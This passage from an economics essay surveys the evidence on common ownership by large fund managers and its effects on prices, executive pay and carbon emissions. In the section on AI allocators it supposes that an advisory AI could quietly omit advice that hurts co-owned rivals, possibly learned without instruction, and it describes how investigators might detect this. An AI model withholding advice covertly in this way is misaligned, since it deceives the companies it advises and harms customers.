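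In a shorter article of the same name, Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson describe some patterns behind the scores. Under the common ownership theory, Kellogg's should compete harder than its rivals because it has a large undiversified owner, yet its margins are relatively high. Quaker should compete least aggressively, yet its prices and margins appear to be low. Post's prices mostly did not follow the changes in its ownership. They also report that an airline-style regression of cereal prices on the modified concentration index would have shown prices 3% to 4% lower for every 1,000 extra points. They take this as a sign that such regressions are unreliable, not that common ownership makes cereal cheaper.

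If the companies followed their full profit weights, average cereal prices would be 5.4% higher than if each ignored its rivals' profits. By comparison, a merger of General Mills and Kellogg's, the two largest manufacturers, would raise prices by 3.3%, and a merger of all four would raise them by 10.3%. The incentive to raise prices is therefore large, though managers do not seem to act on all of it.

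Companies might still apply part of the weight that common ownership theory assigns to rivals' profits. Backus and colleagues repeated their test with companies applying only a fraction of each weight. They could reject fractions of 30% or more, but at 10% or 20% the predicted prices were too close to those of companies maximizing only their own profits for the test to distinguish them. If the price effect shrinks in proportion, a company that applies 20% of its weights would charge about 1% more than one that applies none. In Kennedy and colleagues' model of airline pricing, the confidence interval had a similar upper limit of about 30%.

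### Why profit weights rose

The potential effect in other industries depends on how large the profit weights are. In *Common Ownership in America*, Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson investigated why the average weight between S&P 500 companies rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. It had reached 0.5 by 1999, so about three-fifths of the increase came before 2000, when the Big Three held only about 6% of the average company. By the end of 2017 they held 21%.

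Backus and colleagues split the weight that company A puts on company B's profit into two parts:

weight = overlap × √(concentration of B's owners ÷ concentration of A's owners).

Overlap is 0 if no investor holds both companies, and 1 if every investor's stake in B is the same multiple of that investor's stake in A. Concentration is the sum of the squared stakes. In the earlier example of a fund with 10% of A and 20% of B, the overlap is about 1 and the square root of B's concentration divided by A's (0.04/0.01) is 2, which gives A's weight of 2.

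In the other direction, the fraction under the square root is inverted, so B's weight on A is one half. If owners become more concentrated at every company, the top and bottom of the fraction both rise and the changes largely cancel, so growing concentration cannot explain much of the rise in the average weight. Most of that rise must come from overlap, and average overlap did rise almost exactly in step with the average weight. Conlon's *Research Statement* (2021) attributes this to nearly all investors becoming more diversified, and not only to the growth of BlackRock and Vanguard.

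Backus and colleagues recalculated the 2017 average under other ownership structures, though they give no percentage for how much of the rise the Big Three caused. Splitting BlackRock and Vanguard into two equal halves each, with the same mix of shares, lowers the average from about 0.7 to 0.62. This suggests that the two managers' size accounts for about a sixth of the increase since 1980. If companies ignored both managers, the average would be 0.46, roughly its level in 2000. That removes about half of the increase, but the drop reflects the managers' diversification as well as their size, because they are more diversified than most of the investors who would be left in control.

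They also recalculated the weights as if the two managers had merged, which raised the average to about 0.8. This gives a rough idea of what would happen if BlackRock and Vanguard let one AI system vote all their shares in their joint interest. The history of the weights suggests that profit weights could also rise without any manager growing, if separate managers took advice from the same system and their portfolios became more alike. Both inferences are based on human fund managers and assume that companies respond to the weights.

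There are good reasons to doubt that companies respond fully. Backus and colleagues put the average weights into a simple model of eight identical competitors and found that prices would have risen from 21% above cost in 1980 to 56% in 2017. Other economists had measured an increase from 21% to 61% among listed companies, so common ownership could in principle account for almost 90% of the increase. But the measured markups grew substantially in the 1980s, while most of the growth in the model comes after 2010.

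The predicted rise in profits also depends heavily on all eight companies having shared owners. If just one has none, profits rise by about 70% over the period instead of more than tripling, because that company keeps undercutting the rest. Many real markets have a private or foreign competitor that could do the same. Taken literally, the weights also imply that by 2017 more than 10% of S&P 500 companies had reason to hand profits over to another company, because they valued a dollar of its profit more than a dollar of their own. Backus and colleagues find it implausible that so many companies were doing this.

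### The cost if every company followed its weights

*A Tale of Two Networks* (Ederer and Pellegrino, 2025) estimates what common ownership would cost the whole US economy if companies did follow their profit weights. The model covers US public companies from 1995 to 2021, and each company chooses how much to produce. It uses a text-based measure of how similar companies' products are instead of sorting companies into industries. Shared owners matter most when two companies sell similar products, because one company's extra output then reduces the other's profit most.

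Ederer and Pellegrino measure the cost as a loss of total surplus, which is companies' profits plus consumer surplus. These are their estimates for 2021, in trillions of dollars:

| How companies behave | Profits | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximizes its own profit | 2.17 | 7.40 | 9.57 |
| Each follows its profit weights | 3.30 | 5.00 | 8.30 |
| One decision-maker controls them all | 4.14 | 3.49 | 7.63 |

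When companies follow the weights, total surplus falls by 13.2%, compared with 1.4% in 1995. Consumers lose $2.4 trillion, almost a third of their surplus, and companies gain $1.1 trillion. Households own the companies in this model, so they get part of the money back as profit. In practice, that profit would go mainly to people who own a lot of stock.

Ederer and Pellegrino acknowledge that they assume common ownership weakens competition, rather than measuring whether it does. They model the 2021 economy as one in which companies already compete less hard against commonly owned rivals, then calculate how much better off people would be if companies stopped holding back. If managers ignore their shareholders' other investments, the loss is zero, however much ownership overlaps. The estimate also leaves out possible benefits, such as companies investing more in research when their shareholders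 also profit from rivals' use of it, and possible harms, such as lower wages or outright collusion.

The estimated loss depends on how much influence shareholders are assumed to have over managers. If only shareholders with at least 5% of a company have any influence, the loss in 2021 is 9.2% of total surplus. If investors pay less attention to companies that make up a small part of their portfolios, it is 10.2%. The lowest estimate, about 3.5%, assumes that managers are partly insulated from shareholders and that the typical company applies only 29% of each profit weight, a fraction taken from Azar and Ribeiro's research. The cereal test begins to reject common ownership at close to that fraction, so even Ederer and Pellegrino's lowest estimate is near the upper limit of what is consistent with the cereal evidence.

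### Prices in 52 industries

*Common Ownership and Prices* (2025), by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, looks for a link between common ownership and prices across 52 industries from 2000 through 2023. The committee is a nonprofit funded by individuals, foundations and corporations. Its members include Vanguard's head of regulatory and public policy, a co-founder of BlackRock, executives from other financial firms and several professors. The committee strongly opposes government restrictions on common ownership, and many of these firms would lose business if such restrictions were adopted.

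The study compared quarterly changes in producer prices with quarterly changes in MHHI delta, the measure from the original airline study. It found no statistically significant link across 4,097 observations. When the committee examined each industry separately, none had a positive link at the usual 95% confidence level, and communications had a clearly negative one. (Engineering and accounting services came closest to a positive result according to a footnote, but railroads did according to the table of results.) The committee reached the same conclusion using a version of the measure without market shares.

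The committee's claim that its results firmly disprove a general anticompetitive effect is too strong. The study treats all food products as one industry, so cereal prices are mixed with the prices of foods that barely compete with cereal. The banking category contains an average of 671 companies, many of which serve different towns. Ownership also changes slowly, and companies might take years to respond, so comparing changes within a quarter could easily miss the effect. The published tables give no margins of error, so readers cannot tell whether the study could have detected a price increase of 1% or 2%. The study also relies mainly on an index that the committee describes as flawed when other researchers use it.

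An earlier study by Koch, Panayides and Thomas is harder to dismiss because it used five measures of common ownership. The committee reports that the study covered 78 industries from 1997 to 2012 and found no significant link between any of these measures and prices. Ederer and Tecu object that economists have largely abandoned this kind of comparison, since the same outside events can change both market structure and prices. They put more trust in Boller and Scott Morton, who studied what happens when a company joins the S&P 500 and index funds buy its shares. Its competitors' stock prices rose, and they rose more when common ownership increased more. This suggests that investors expect higher profits across many industries, but it does not show that customers paid higher prices.

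### Fewer antitrust cases

If common owners encouraged companies to fix prices, lawsuits should be more frequent where ownership overlaps more. In *Does Common Ownership Raise Antitrust Concerns?* (January 2025), Masulis summarized a study with Li, Liu and Zein that tested this using antitrust cases brought by the US government and by consumers. They found no robust increase in the number of cases as common ownership rose, and if anything the correlation was negative. Mergers between large financial institutions and additions to the S&P 500, both of which change who owns a company, produced no increase either.

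Masulis offers two explanations. One is managerial slack, since collusion takes effort and diversified shareholders may push managers less hard. The other is that common ownership reduces the incentive to collude. Ederer and Tecu say this could happen because companies that share owners already compete less aggressively, so a secret agreement adds less to their profits. They also note an opposing effect. A company with shared owners gains less from cheating on such an agreement, which makes the agreement more stable.

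The second explanation shows why the lawsuits cannot settle the question about prices. A company that raises its prices on its own, because its shareholders also own its rivals, has made no agreement with anyone and may never face a case. Prices can therefore be higher even where there are fewer lawsuits. Masulis acknowledges that antitrust cases are also rare, which makes any link hard to detect, so the researchers looked at two practices that could help companies collude, sharing directors and setting executives' pay by comparison with rivals. Both were less common where ownership overlapped more. Other studies that Ederer and Tecu cite found the opposite for shared directors, so this evidence is mixed too.

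### Drugs, banks and seeds

The most interesting evidence of harm outside airlines concerns whether companies enter a market. When a brand-name drug loses its legal protection, generic companies can start selling cheaper copies. Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estanol (2025), reviewed by Ederer and Tecu, found that generic companies were significantly less likely to enter when they shared more owners with the brand's manufacturer. Shared owners have an unusually clear interest in keeping the generic out, because it can take far more profit from the brand than it earns for its own maker.

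The committee objects that the data, which run from 2004 to 2014, include the financial crisis. Lewellen and Lowry had shown that the crisis, not common ownership, explained several earlier findings about how companies behave. The concern is fair, but the committee does not show that the crisis distorted the drug results.

The cereal test could not have found an effect like this one, because it takes the existing companies and products as given. Ederer and Tecu also describe a study of airlines by Ruiz-Pérez. In its best-fitting model, airlines follow their full profit weights when they decide which routes to enter but ignore them when they set fares. If other industries work the same way, studies of pricing will understate the harm. An owner would also find it easier to influence a few large decisions about entering markets than thousands of individual prices.

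Evidence from banks is weaker. Azar, Raina and Schmalz found higher account fees and lower interest rates for savers where banks had more owners in common, but Gramlich and Grundl found no conclusive link after taking market shares out of the measure. For corn, soybean and cotton seed, Torshizi and Clapp attributed about 6% to 14% of the price increase between 1997 and 2017 to common ownership. If a bag of seed went from $100 to $200, for example, common ownership would account for $6 to $14 of the $100 increase.

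### From no effect to the conditional maximum

Estimates anywhere from zero to the full effect of the profit weights are defensible. The cereal figure in the middle row assumes that the price effect shrinks in proportion to the weight.

| Share of the profit weights that managers apply | Cereal prices | Total surplus from US public companies, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No change | No loss |
| About 30% | About 1.6% higher | About 3.5% lower |
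| All | 5.4% higher | 13.2% lower |

An effect of zero requires managers to ignore their shareholders' stakes in rivals in every decision, including whether to enter a market. The cereal test and the cross-industry studies are consistent with this, but the drug study is not. The maximum effect requires that shareholders' influence matches their stakes, and that managers know what their shareholders own elsewhere and fully act on it. The best tests of pricing reject the maximum for cereal and, less conclusively, for airlines. For today's human-run companies, the evidence supports an effect on prices between zero and the middle row, with more uncertainty about entry.

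AI allocators could push the outcome up this range without buying more shares. The average profit weight is already near 0.7 and has limited room to grow, but managers seem to apply less than a third of it. A system that calculated how each decision would affect the whole portfolio, and voted accordingly, could raise that fraction. If one system controlled every public company and maximized their combined profit, Ederer and Pellegrino's single-decision-maker case would apply, and the loss of total surplus would be about 20%.

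## Executive pay and owners who give no orders

A profit weight can affect prices only if the shareholders' interest in a rival somehow influences the people who run the company. Chief executives may not know what else their largest shareholders own, and they usually leave prices to staff below them. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2023) describes a mechanism that works without instructions from shareholders. Diversified owners accept contracts that tie the chief executive's pay less closely to profit, so the chief executive does less to cut costs and the company charges more.

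### From the pay contract to the price

In the model, each company has a controlling owner, a chief executive and pricing staff. The owner offers the chief executive a salary plus a share of profit, α. The chief executive decides how much effort to put into lowering the cost of each unit. The pricing staff take that cost as given and set the price that earns their own company the most. Only the owner cares about a rival's profit, and the profit weight measures how much.

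Two equations connect the contract to the price:

effort = α ÷ χ

price = (A + b × unit cost + a × rival's price) ÷ 2b

χ (chi) measures how burdensome effort is to the chief executive, and *A* is the basic level of demand. The company loses *b* sales when it raises its own price by a dollar and gains *a* sales when the rival does. One unit of effort lowers the company's unit cost by a dollar, which lowers its price by 50 cents before the rival reacts. The rival loses customers, so it cuts its own price. An owner with a stake in the rival takes the rival's loss into account and therefore offers a smaller α.

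Suppose companies A and B each sell 100,000 units, minus 2,000 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1,000 for every dollar of the other's. Each unit costs $10 to make. Both charge $40, sell 60,000 units and earn $1.8 million. If A's chief executive cuts the cost to $9, A's price falls to $39.47 and B's to $39.87. A's profit rises by about $56,400 and B's falls by about $16,000.

Suppose this cost cut requires A's owner to spend $50,000 on a larger bonus and on negotiating the contract. An owner with no stake in B pays, because A gains more than $50,000. An owner with a profit weight of 0.7 subtracts $11,200 for B's loss and does not pay, because the remaining gain of about $45,000 is less than the $50,000 expense.

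If A and B have separate owners, both owners pay for the cost cut. Each gains only about $40,000 from it, because the other company's costs have also fallen, so both end up worse off than if neither had paid. Shared owners avoid this loss, but customers pay $40 instead of $39.33. In the full model, more common ownership also raises profits after executive pay, even though every company becomes less efficient.

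The example also shows why studies of profit margins could miss the harm. Without the cost cut, A charges more but earns a margin of $30 per unit instead of $30.47. The cereal test found little sign that shared owners raise margins, which is consistent with this model, where they raise costs. Antón and colleagues cite a study of consumer goods by Aslan, which found that prices rose with common ownership mostly because costs did.

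Executives can end up with weak incentives even if owners don't deliberately choose them. In a variant of the model, the chief executive gets a weak default contract unless the owner spends time and money to change it. Above a certain profit weight, the owner doesn't bother. The paper's contrasting case is Virgin America before Alaska Airlines absorbed it. Richard Branson, his Virgin Group and the investment firm Cyrus Capital held about 70% of the airline and had no large stakes in its competitors. Virgin America was known for aggressive pricing, though one airline is only an illustration.

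### Chief executives' pay from 1992 to 2019

Antón and colleagues tested the link between shared owners and pay using data on listed US companies. They measured incentives by how much a chief executive's wealth would grow if the company doubled in value, divided by annual pay. This ratio averages about 20. In 2019, the average chief executive of an S&P 500 company was paid $14.8 million. With that pay and a ratio of 20, a chief executive would gain $148 million if the company's value rose by 50% (20 × 0.5 × $14.8 million).

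They ranked companies by their average profit weight on competitors and estimated how the logarithm of pay sensitivity changed with that rank. The regression included constants for each company and for each industry in each year. The coefficient on rank was −0.222, so moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of common ownership multiplies pay sensitivity by e^(−0.222 × 0.5), or 0.895, a drop of 10.5%. Other measures of ownership and pay gave drops of 5% to 11%.

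In the example, a 10.5% drop means the chief executive gains about $132 million instead of $148 million. That is still a strong reason to cut costs, so any effect of the weaker incentives on prices is probably small. Antón and colleagues did not estimate how much the weaker incentives raised costs or prices.

Companies with more shared owners might also pay differently for unrelated reasons. To address this, Antón and colleagues used additions to the S&P 500, as Boller and Scott Morton had in their study of stock prices. Suppose company A is already in the index and its rival B joins. A keeps the same shareholders, but those that track the index now own more of B, so A's weight on B's profit rises. The researchers compared companies like A with index members in other industries over the five years before and after each addition. Pay sensitivity at companies like A did not decline relative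 to the comparison group before the rival joined, and it fell gradually afterward.

In *The Strategies of Anticompetitive Common Ownership* (2020), Hemphill and Kahan criticized an earlier draft of this research for leaving many founders and other large individual holders out of its ownership data. The 2022 version adds them. Hemphill and Kahan also point out that fund managers have weaker reasons than hedge funds to press for anything, so companies might have weak performance pay whether or not the fund managers that own them also own rivals. The index test best answers this objection, because A's owners stay the same and only their stakes in C change.

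Other research on pay is mixed. According to Hemphill and Kahan, DeSimone found mostly no significant relationship between common ownership and performance pay. Kwon found that where common ownership was higher, more pay depended on beating rivals, which should make companies compete harder. Liang found that chief executives earned more when rivals with a large shareholder in common did well, which should make companies compete less. There is suggestive evidence that shared owners weaken performance pay, but much less evidence that this raises prices.

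### Hemphill and Kahan's classification

Economists and lawyers have proposed other mechanisms besides pay. Hemphill and Kahan, law professors at New York University, first ask whether a company's other shareholders would object. If a common owner helped airlines form a cartel, all of the airlines' shareholders would profit. Most research on common ownership cannot detect this, because its measures fall when a company has large undiversified owners, even though those owners would also welcome a cartel. The measures suit cases where shareholders' interests conflict because a common owner benefits when one company gives up profit to help another.

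Suppose a fund manager holds 10% of American Airlines and 10% of Delta, but no shares in United. American could cut fares on a route where it competes with Delta, cut fares on one where it competes with United, or move its headquarters somewhere cheaper. Suppose also that each step would raise American's profit by the same amount. Only the fare cut on the Delta route would hurt the manager's other holding. Hemphill and Kahan distinguish mechanisms that discourage all three steps from those that target the fare cut on the Delta route. They also separate active mechanisms, in which the manager votes or makes demands, from passive ones.

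| Mechanism | What the fund manager does | Can the price studies detect it? | Hemphill and Kahan's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the board, passive | Does not ask American for stronger performance pay | No | Feasible with very low risk, but mostly ineffective |
| Across the board, active | Supports weaker performance pay | No | Sometimes feasible with low risk, but mostly ineffective |
| Targeted, active | Tells American to keep fares up on the Delta route | Yes | Very difficult, with high risk |
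| Targeted, passive (selective omission) | Recommends the other two steps and says nothing about the Delta route | Yes | Difficult but feasible, with low risk |

Weak performance pay also discourages the headquarters move and the fare cut on the United route. Hemphill and Kahan think it makes sense only where most of a manager's effort would otherwise go into taking business from companies in the same portfolio. Antón and colleagues' model may overstate the appeal of weak pay, because its chief executives can only lower the cost per unit, which always hurts rivals. Real chief executives can also save money in ways that don't affect rivals' profits.

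Hemphill and Kahan also doubt that comparing airline routes could reveal an effect of weak pay incentives, because these would raise an airline's costs on every route. The model partly answers this doubt, because in it an airline with high costs charges more on a route where its competitor also has shared owners and high costs than on one where it faces a lower-cost competitor with undiversified owners. Fares can therefore vary with the ownership of the airlines on each route, even though nobody gives orders about individual routes.

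A targeted demand avoids weakening incentives across the whole company but is hard to carry out. The fund manager must work out which action hurts its portfolio, tell the company, get it to comply and check that it does. The fund manager's industry analysts know about costs and capacity but do not control votes, while its voting staff know little about individual routes. In one sample of 57,584 earnings calls, BlackRock analysts took part in only 173 and Fidelity analysts in 74.

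Funds run by the same firm can also have conflicting interests. At the end of 2016, Fidelity as a whole held 5.5% of Southwest, 7.6% of JetBlue and 10.7% of Spirit, but its Contrafund held 2% of Southwest and no other airline. Contrafund would lose if Southwest sacrificed profit to help JetBlue, even if Fidelity's combined holdings gained.

A targeted demand would require many people to take part, some of them against their own interests, so Hemphill and Kahan would expect evidence to leak out. They had seen none by 2020, which they take as a reason to doubt that such demands are common. Ederer and Tecu report that several US states have since accused large fund managers of anticompetitive dealings with coal companies.

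Selective omission needs much less coordination. An analyst who has recommended both American and Delta gives American useful advice but does not suggest a fare cut that would hurt Delta. The analyst's bosses don't need to know, and American can follow the advice willingly because it all raises American's profit. An owner who stays silent is also unlikely to breach a legal duty to any fund.

Selective omission could produce the pattern in the airline study. Airlines hear more advice to raise fares that are too low to maximize profit when common owners replace thousands of small shareholders, and less advice to cut fares that are too high when common owners replace a large undiversified owner. Both changes raise average fares. Hemphill and Kahan consider selective omission the only mechanism that is both plausible for fund managers and supported by existing evidence, but they don't claim that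 anyone practices it. Its effect could be tiny if analysts rarely suggest fare cuts or airlines ignore the suggestions.

Common owners who push for cheaper headquarters and for fare cuts on the United route make American more efficient, which small, scattered shareholders would not do. These benefits make harm harder to judge, because whether customers gain or lose overall depends on who would otherwise own the shares.

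### A fund manager's share of the gain

Even a plausible mechanism may not be worth the effort to a fund manager, because the manager earns only a small percentage of the money managed. Suppose a manager's index funds hold 7% of a company worth $50 billion, and the manager's advice raises the company's value by 1%, or $500 million. The funds' investors gain $35 million. In 2016, US index funds that held stocks charged an average of 0.09% a year, so the manager's annual fees would rise by $31,500. At the 0.82% average for active funds, they would rise by $287,000. An individual who owned the same 7% would keep the whole $35 million.

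Analysts at mutual fund companies expected to earn about $389,000 on average in 2018. To cover one analyst's pay with a year's extra fees, the index manager's advice would have to add 1% to the value of about 12 such companies. (The fees continue for as long as investors stay, so the advice could pay off over several years.)

Lewellen and Lewellen (2022), in *Institutional Investors and Corporate Governance*, estimated these incentives for actual institutions in 2017. The average institution would earn an extra $129,000 a year in fees if one of its holdings rose 1% in value. This includes fees on the new money that better returns attract. The estimates ranged from $19,600 for holdings in small companies to $307,600 for large ones. These sums are too small to justify much legal risk or staff time on any one company.

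A manager's fees can fall when the value of its portfolio rises. Hemphill and Kahan give the example of Primecap, an investment firm that held 5.2% of Alaska Air and 6.3% of United at the end of 2016. Suppose Primecap persuaded United to do something that cost United $500 million and earned Alaska Air $700 million. Primecap's portfolio would gain $36.4 million on Alaska Air and lose $31.5 million on United, for a net gain of $4.9 million. At the firm's average fee of 0.52%, that gain would add about $25,000 a year to its fees. But most of the Alaska Air shares were in a fund that paid Primecap about 0.36%, while nearly half of the United shares were in accounts that paid about 0.65%. With these differences included, Primecap's fees would fall by about $10,000.

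Higher returns can attract new investors, but they mostly respond to a fund's performance against its benchmark. An index fund is designed to match its benchmark, so it gains little this way. If an active fund holds less Delta stock than its benchmark, it looks better when Delta's shares fall, so its manager has a reason to want American to compete harder with Delta. In one of Hemphill and Kahan's examples, the MHHI delta is 3,333 points by the usual calculation but zero when they count only the incentive to beat a benchmark.

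Researchers disagree about whether index funds' weak incentives make companies worse run. *Corporate Governance Implications of the Growth in Indexing*, a survey of the evidence, cites some studies finding that index funds reduce company managers' power and others finding the opposite. Heath, Ringgenberg and Macciocchi (2026), in *The Economics of Investor Engagement*, used simulations to show that the result depends on which investors index funds displace. If active fund managers leave the market instead of all shrinking in proportion, investors' engagement with companies creates less value in total. AI-run funds that drove active fund managers out could have the same effect, unless they took over the work of advising companies.

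### If an AI system did the analysis

Hemphill and Kahan describe obstacles for firms staffed by people, so applying their points to an AI allocator is an inference. It requires assuming that the system can estimate how rivals affect one another and can draft advice for a company about as well as a human analyst.

The cost of analysis would change most. The S&P 500 has about 125,000 possible pairs of companies. If an AI system could check whether a pair competes, and how one company's conduct affects the other, for a hypothetical $10, all the pairs would cost about $1.2 million, roughly the pay of three analysts. A detailed review of one company might cost $1,000. The fee incentive would be as small as before, but for the index manager with 7% of a $50 billion company, the extra fees would cover that review within a year if it raised the company's value by just 0.03%.

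Selective omission would then become practical for index managers. They now have few analysts and give little specific business advice, so they have little to leave out. A system that advised every company in the index could find many ways to save money and also notice which fare cuts would hurt another holding. Customers might benefit from the savings and lose from advice to raise prices, compared with having an index manager that gives no advice. They would probably be worse off than with an undiversified owner who pushes for every profitable fare cut.

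Whether the system leaves out harmful advice depends on its objective. A system told to raise each company's value separately would recommend the fare cut on the Delta route, while one told to maximize the value of the whole portfolio might leave it out, even if the fund manager would earn almost nothing from that decision. The fee argument therefore applies to the people who choose the objective, not to each piece of advice. Managers might choose the portfolio objective simply because it sounds like good service to diversified clients.

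A different contract could strengthen the motive considerably. A model provider that charges a flat subscription earns the same amount whatever happens to Alaska Air or United. If it instead receives 10% of portfolio gains, it earns $490,000 from the $4.9 million in the Primecap example, about 20 times the annual fee calculated at Primecap's average rate.

In the model where owners tolerate weak pay incentives because changing them is too much trouble, AI could also make companies compete harder and so reduce the harm from common ownership. In the two-company example, the owner with a profit weight of 0.7 refused to spend $50,000 on a stronger pay contract. If an AI system did most of the design and negotiation for a total of $30,000, the owner would pay, because the cost cut the contract produces is worth about $45,000 to the owner even after B's loss.

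A very capable system might instead design pay that rewards savings at headquarters but discourages fare cuts on particular routes, which would answer the objection that weak pay incentives are too blunt. In Antón and colleagues' model, owners who can control the incentives of pricing staff raise margins directly and no longer need to make the company inefficient. But someone would still have to persuade the company to adopt those contracts, because shareholders vote on the pay of top executives, not on bonuses for the people who set fares.

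Targeted demands would remain hard for the same reason. AI could identify which fare cut by American would hurt Delta and check whether American made it, but American's managers would still have to agree to earn less. AI also wouldn't remove conflicts between funds run by the same firm. A system that served each fund separately would advise Southwest differently for Fidelity's Contrafund than for a fund that also held JetBlue, so the interests of the combined portfolio would count for less.

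Using AI could raise or lower the risk of getting caught. With fewer analysts and voting staff involved, fewer people could tell a regulator or a journalist, so an absence of leaks would be weaker evidence that the conduct wasn't happening. But an AI system's instructions and logs might show a recommended fare cut and the reason for dropping it, whereas human analysts leave no record of advice they decided not to give. If managers deleted the logs, or the system had learned to avoid such advice without any written instruction, investigators could still run the same system twice, once with the Delta holding and once without it. A fare cut that appeared only in the second run would be strong evidence of selective omission.

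## Carbon emissions and owners of the whole market

An owner with stakes in both American and Delta may gain if American does not compete for Delta's customers, and may also gain if a company stops doing physical damage. An investor who owns a coal-burning power company alongside farms, insurers and seaside hotels loses money on the others as carbon emissions warm the climate. Economists call this an externality, a cost that a company imposes on others without paying for it. A universal owner is an investor who holds so much of the market that harm one company does to others lowers the investor's own returns. The hopeful prediction is that universal owners will press a company to stop a harmful activity whenever it costs the rest of the portfolio more than it earns the company.

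### From pension funds to index funds

*Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon 2022) traces the term "universal owner" to the 1990s, when people used it with pension funds in mind. Robert Monks and Nell Minow argued in 1996 that a pension fund could care about pollution and job retraining, while the owner of a single company would see both as expenses that put the company at a disadvantage to its competitors. In *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), James Hawley and Andrew Williams saw a growing role for universal owners in making public policy.

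Some large investors came to agree. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) reports that in 2017 the head of Japan's Government Pension Fund said the fund's returns depended mainly on the whole market, so it would hire social and environmental experts. *The Long Term Will Be Decided Now* (2025), by the environmental group Sierra Club, still urges investors to treat climate change as a threat to their whole portfolio rather than to particular companies.

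In 2020, the law professor Madison Condon connected this idea to the research on common ownership. If a shareholder in several airlines has reason to care how they affect one another, a shareholder in the whole market has reason to care how an oil company affects all the shareholder's other investments.

### An oil company's loss and the rest of the portfolio

Condon's example is ExxonMobil cutting its production. An owner deciding whether to press for that would compare two amounts:

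loss = stake in the oil company × value the oil company gives up

gain = stake in other companies × climate damage they avoid

In a hypothetical example, a fund manager's funds hold 7% of every listed company, and an oil company would lose $10 billion of its value by cutting emissions. If the cut saves other listed companies $12 billion, the funds lose $700 million on the oil company and gain $840 million on the others, for a net gain of $140 million. The gain depends on four assumptions, and changing any one of them can turn it into a loss.

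| Assumption | Alternative | Funds' gain on other companies | Gain minus the $700 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other producer replaces the lost output | Others replace a quarter of it | $630 million | −$70 million |
| The funds hold 7% of the companies that benefit | They hold 5% | $600 million | −$100 million |
| Listed companies get the whole $12 billion benefit | Half goes to households and unlisted companies | $420 million | −$280 million |
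| The benefit comes at once | It comes in 20 years, and investors discount it at 7% a year | $217 million | −$483 million |

The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock attacked the first assumption, pointing out that a producer such as Saudi Aramco could easily replace the oil that Exxon stopped pumping. In a 2023 reply, also titled *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon accepts that this would deter many portfolio investors from seeking such a cut, except those who expect it to help bring about government limits. An oil company that has already cut its own production has a reason to support a law that binds its competitors.

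Even when the funds gain $140 million, the manager again earns very little from it, about $126,000 a year in extra fees at the average rate for index funds.

### Risks that diversification cannot remove

Gordon makes a different case, based on risk. Holding many stocks largely cancels out the risks specific to each company, such as a failed drug trial, but leaves systematic risk, which affects nearly all of them at once. Gordon therefore thinks index funds should mostly stop trying to improve individual companies and instead use their influence to reduce systematic risk, mainly from climate change, financial crises and social instability.

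Banks are a better example than oil companies. Suppose an activist investor proposes a plan that would add $2 billion to a large bank's value, but would also add a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crisis that wipes $10 trillion off other stocks. The expected loss on those stocks is $10 billion. Funds that own 7% of every company would gain $140 million on the bank and lose an expected $700 million elsewhere. An investor who owns only the bank would bear none of the losses on other stocks. Gordon would have the index manager vote against the activist, and perhaps also against pay packages that tie executives' pay too closely to the bank's own profits. The benefit of avoiding a crisis could also arrive within a few years, so the discount rate matters much less than it does for climate change.

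In comments on a draft, Fisch (2020) asked whether lower systematic risk would also mean lower returns, since investors earn returns for bearing risk. It probably would, but people who already own stocks would gain first. A share that pays $7 a year forever is worth $100 to investors who demand a 7% return and about $117 to investors who accept 6%. People who buy later would earn less and bear less risk.

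### Big Three ownership and later emissions

The best evidence that large diversified owners reduce harm comes from Azar, Duro and colleagues (2021), in *The Big Three and corporate carbon emissions around the world*. They matched companies' emissions from 2005 through 2018 with BlackRock's, Vanguard's and State Street's own reports of which companies they had approached. BlackRock alone met directors or executives of 1,458 companies in the year to June 2019. The three managers were more likely to approach large companies, companies with high emissions, and companies in which they held a bigger stake.

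In the 2020 working-paper version, Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues report that when the Big Three asset managers' stake in a company was one standard deviation larger, its later emissions were about 2% lower. The relationship appeared mainly where the three held a significant stake. It was stronger in later years and as each manager committed more publicly to environmental issues.

Cause and effect could run the other way, because investors may prefer companies that are already preparing to cut emissions. Ormazabal and colleagues first checked that the relationship held within the same company over time, and after allowing for differences between industries and countries in each year. They then used the cutoff between the Russell 1000 index and the Russell 2000, which covers the next 2,000 US companies by size. A company just below the cutoff is among the largest in the Russell 2000, so funds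 that track that index must hold a lot of it. A company just above the cutoff is among the smallest in the Russell 1000 and gets a tiny weight. Small share price movements decide which side a company lands on, and these should have little to do with its plans for emissions. When a company joined the Russell 2000 and the Big Three's stake rose as a result, its emissions later fell.

This makes it more likely that the owners caused the reduction, but only for US companies near the 1,000th rank, which are much smaller than Exxon. A company can also lower its own emissions by selling a dirty plant to a buyer who keeps it running, which doesn't reduce total emissions.

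The test also doesn't show why the managers pushed for cuts. They may have wanted to attract climate-minded clients, or expected new regulations. Tallarita cites research by Dyck and colleagues in which European institutional investors improved companies' environmental scores and American ones did not. Institutions in both places are diversified, so social norms seem to explain the difference better than diversification does.

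### Climate votes through 2026

At Chevron's annual meeting in 2020, most voting shareholders backed a resolution asking the company to bring its lobbying into line with the Paris climate agreement. Some climate resolutions elsewhere won nearly 60% support. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, presented Condon's theory as an intriguing explanation for this support. But *From Passive Owners to Planet Savers?* (Baines and Hager, 2022) found that the Big Three opposed shareholder action far more often than they supported it at the listed fossil fuel, cement and mining companies responsible for much of the world's industrial emissions.

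Vanguard and BlackRock then also withdrew publicly from the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, an alliance committed to eliminating net emissions from its members' portfolios by 2050. Vanguard left in December 2022, and BlackRock left in January 2025, shortly after Texas and other states sued all of the Big Three over coal.

*Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that no environmental proposal won a majority in the 2025 or 2026 voting season. The number of environmental and social proposals that reached a vote fell by 47% between the two seasons. Regulatory changes account for part of the decline, so the count is a poor measure of what shareholders want. Average support for all shareholder proposals, however, rose from 24.3% to 27.9%, and proposals on disclosing political spending averaged a record 42%.

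The Big Three's portfolios remained at least as diversified over these years, and their stakes grew. If diversification had been the main reason for their climate votes in 2020, their support should have held up. Pressure from clients and politicians fits the rise and fall in support better, though no study has separated the two explanations.

### Harm outside the portfolio

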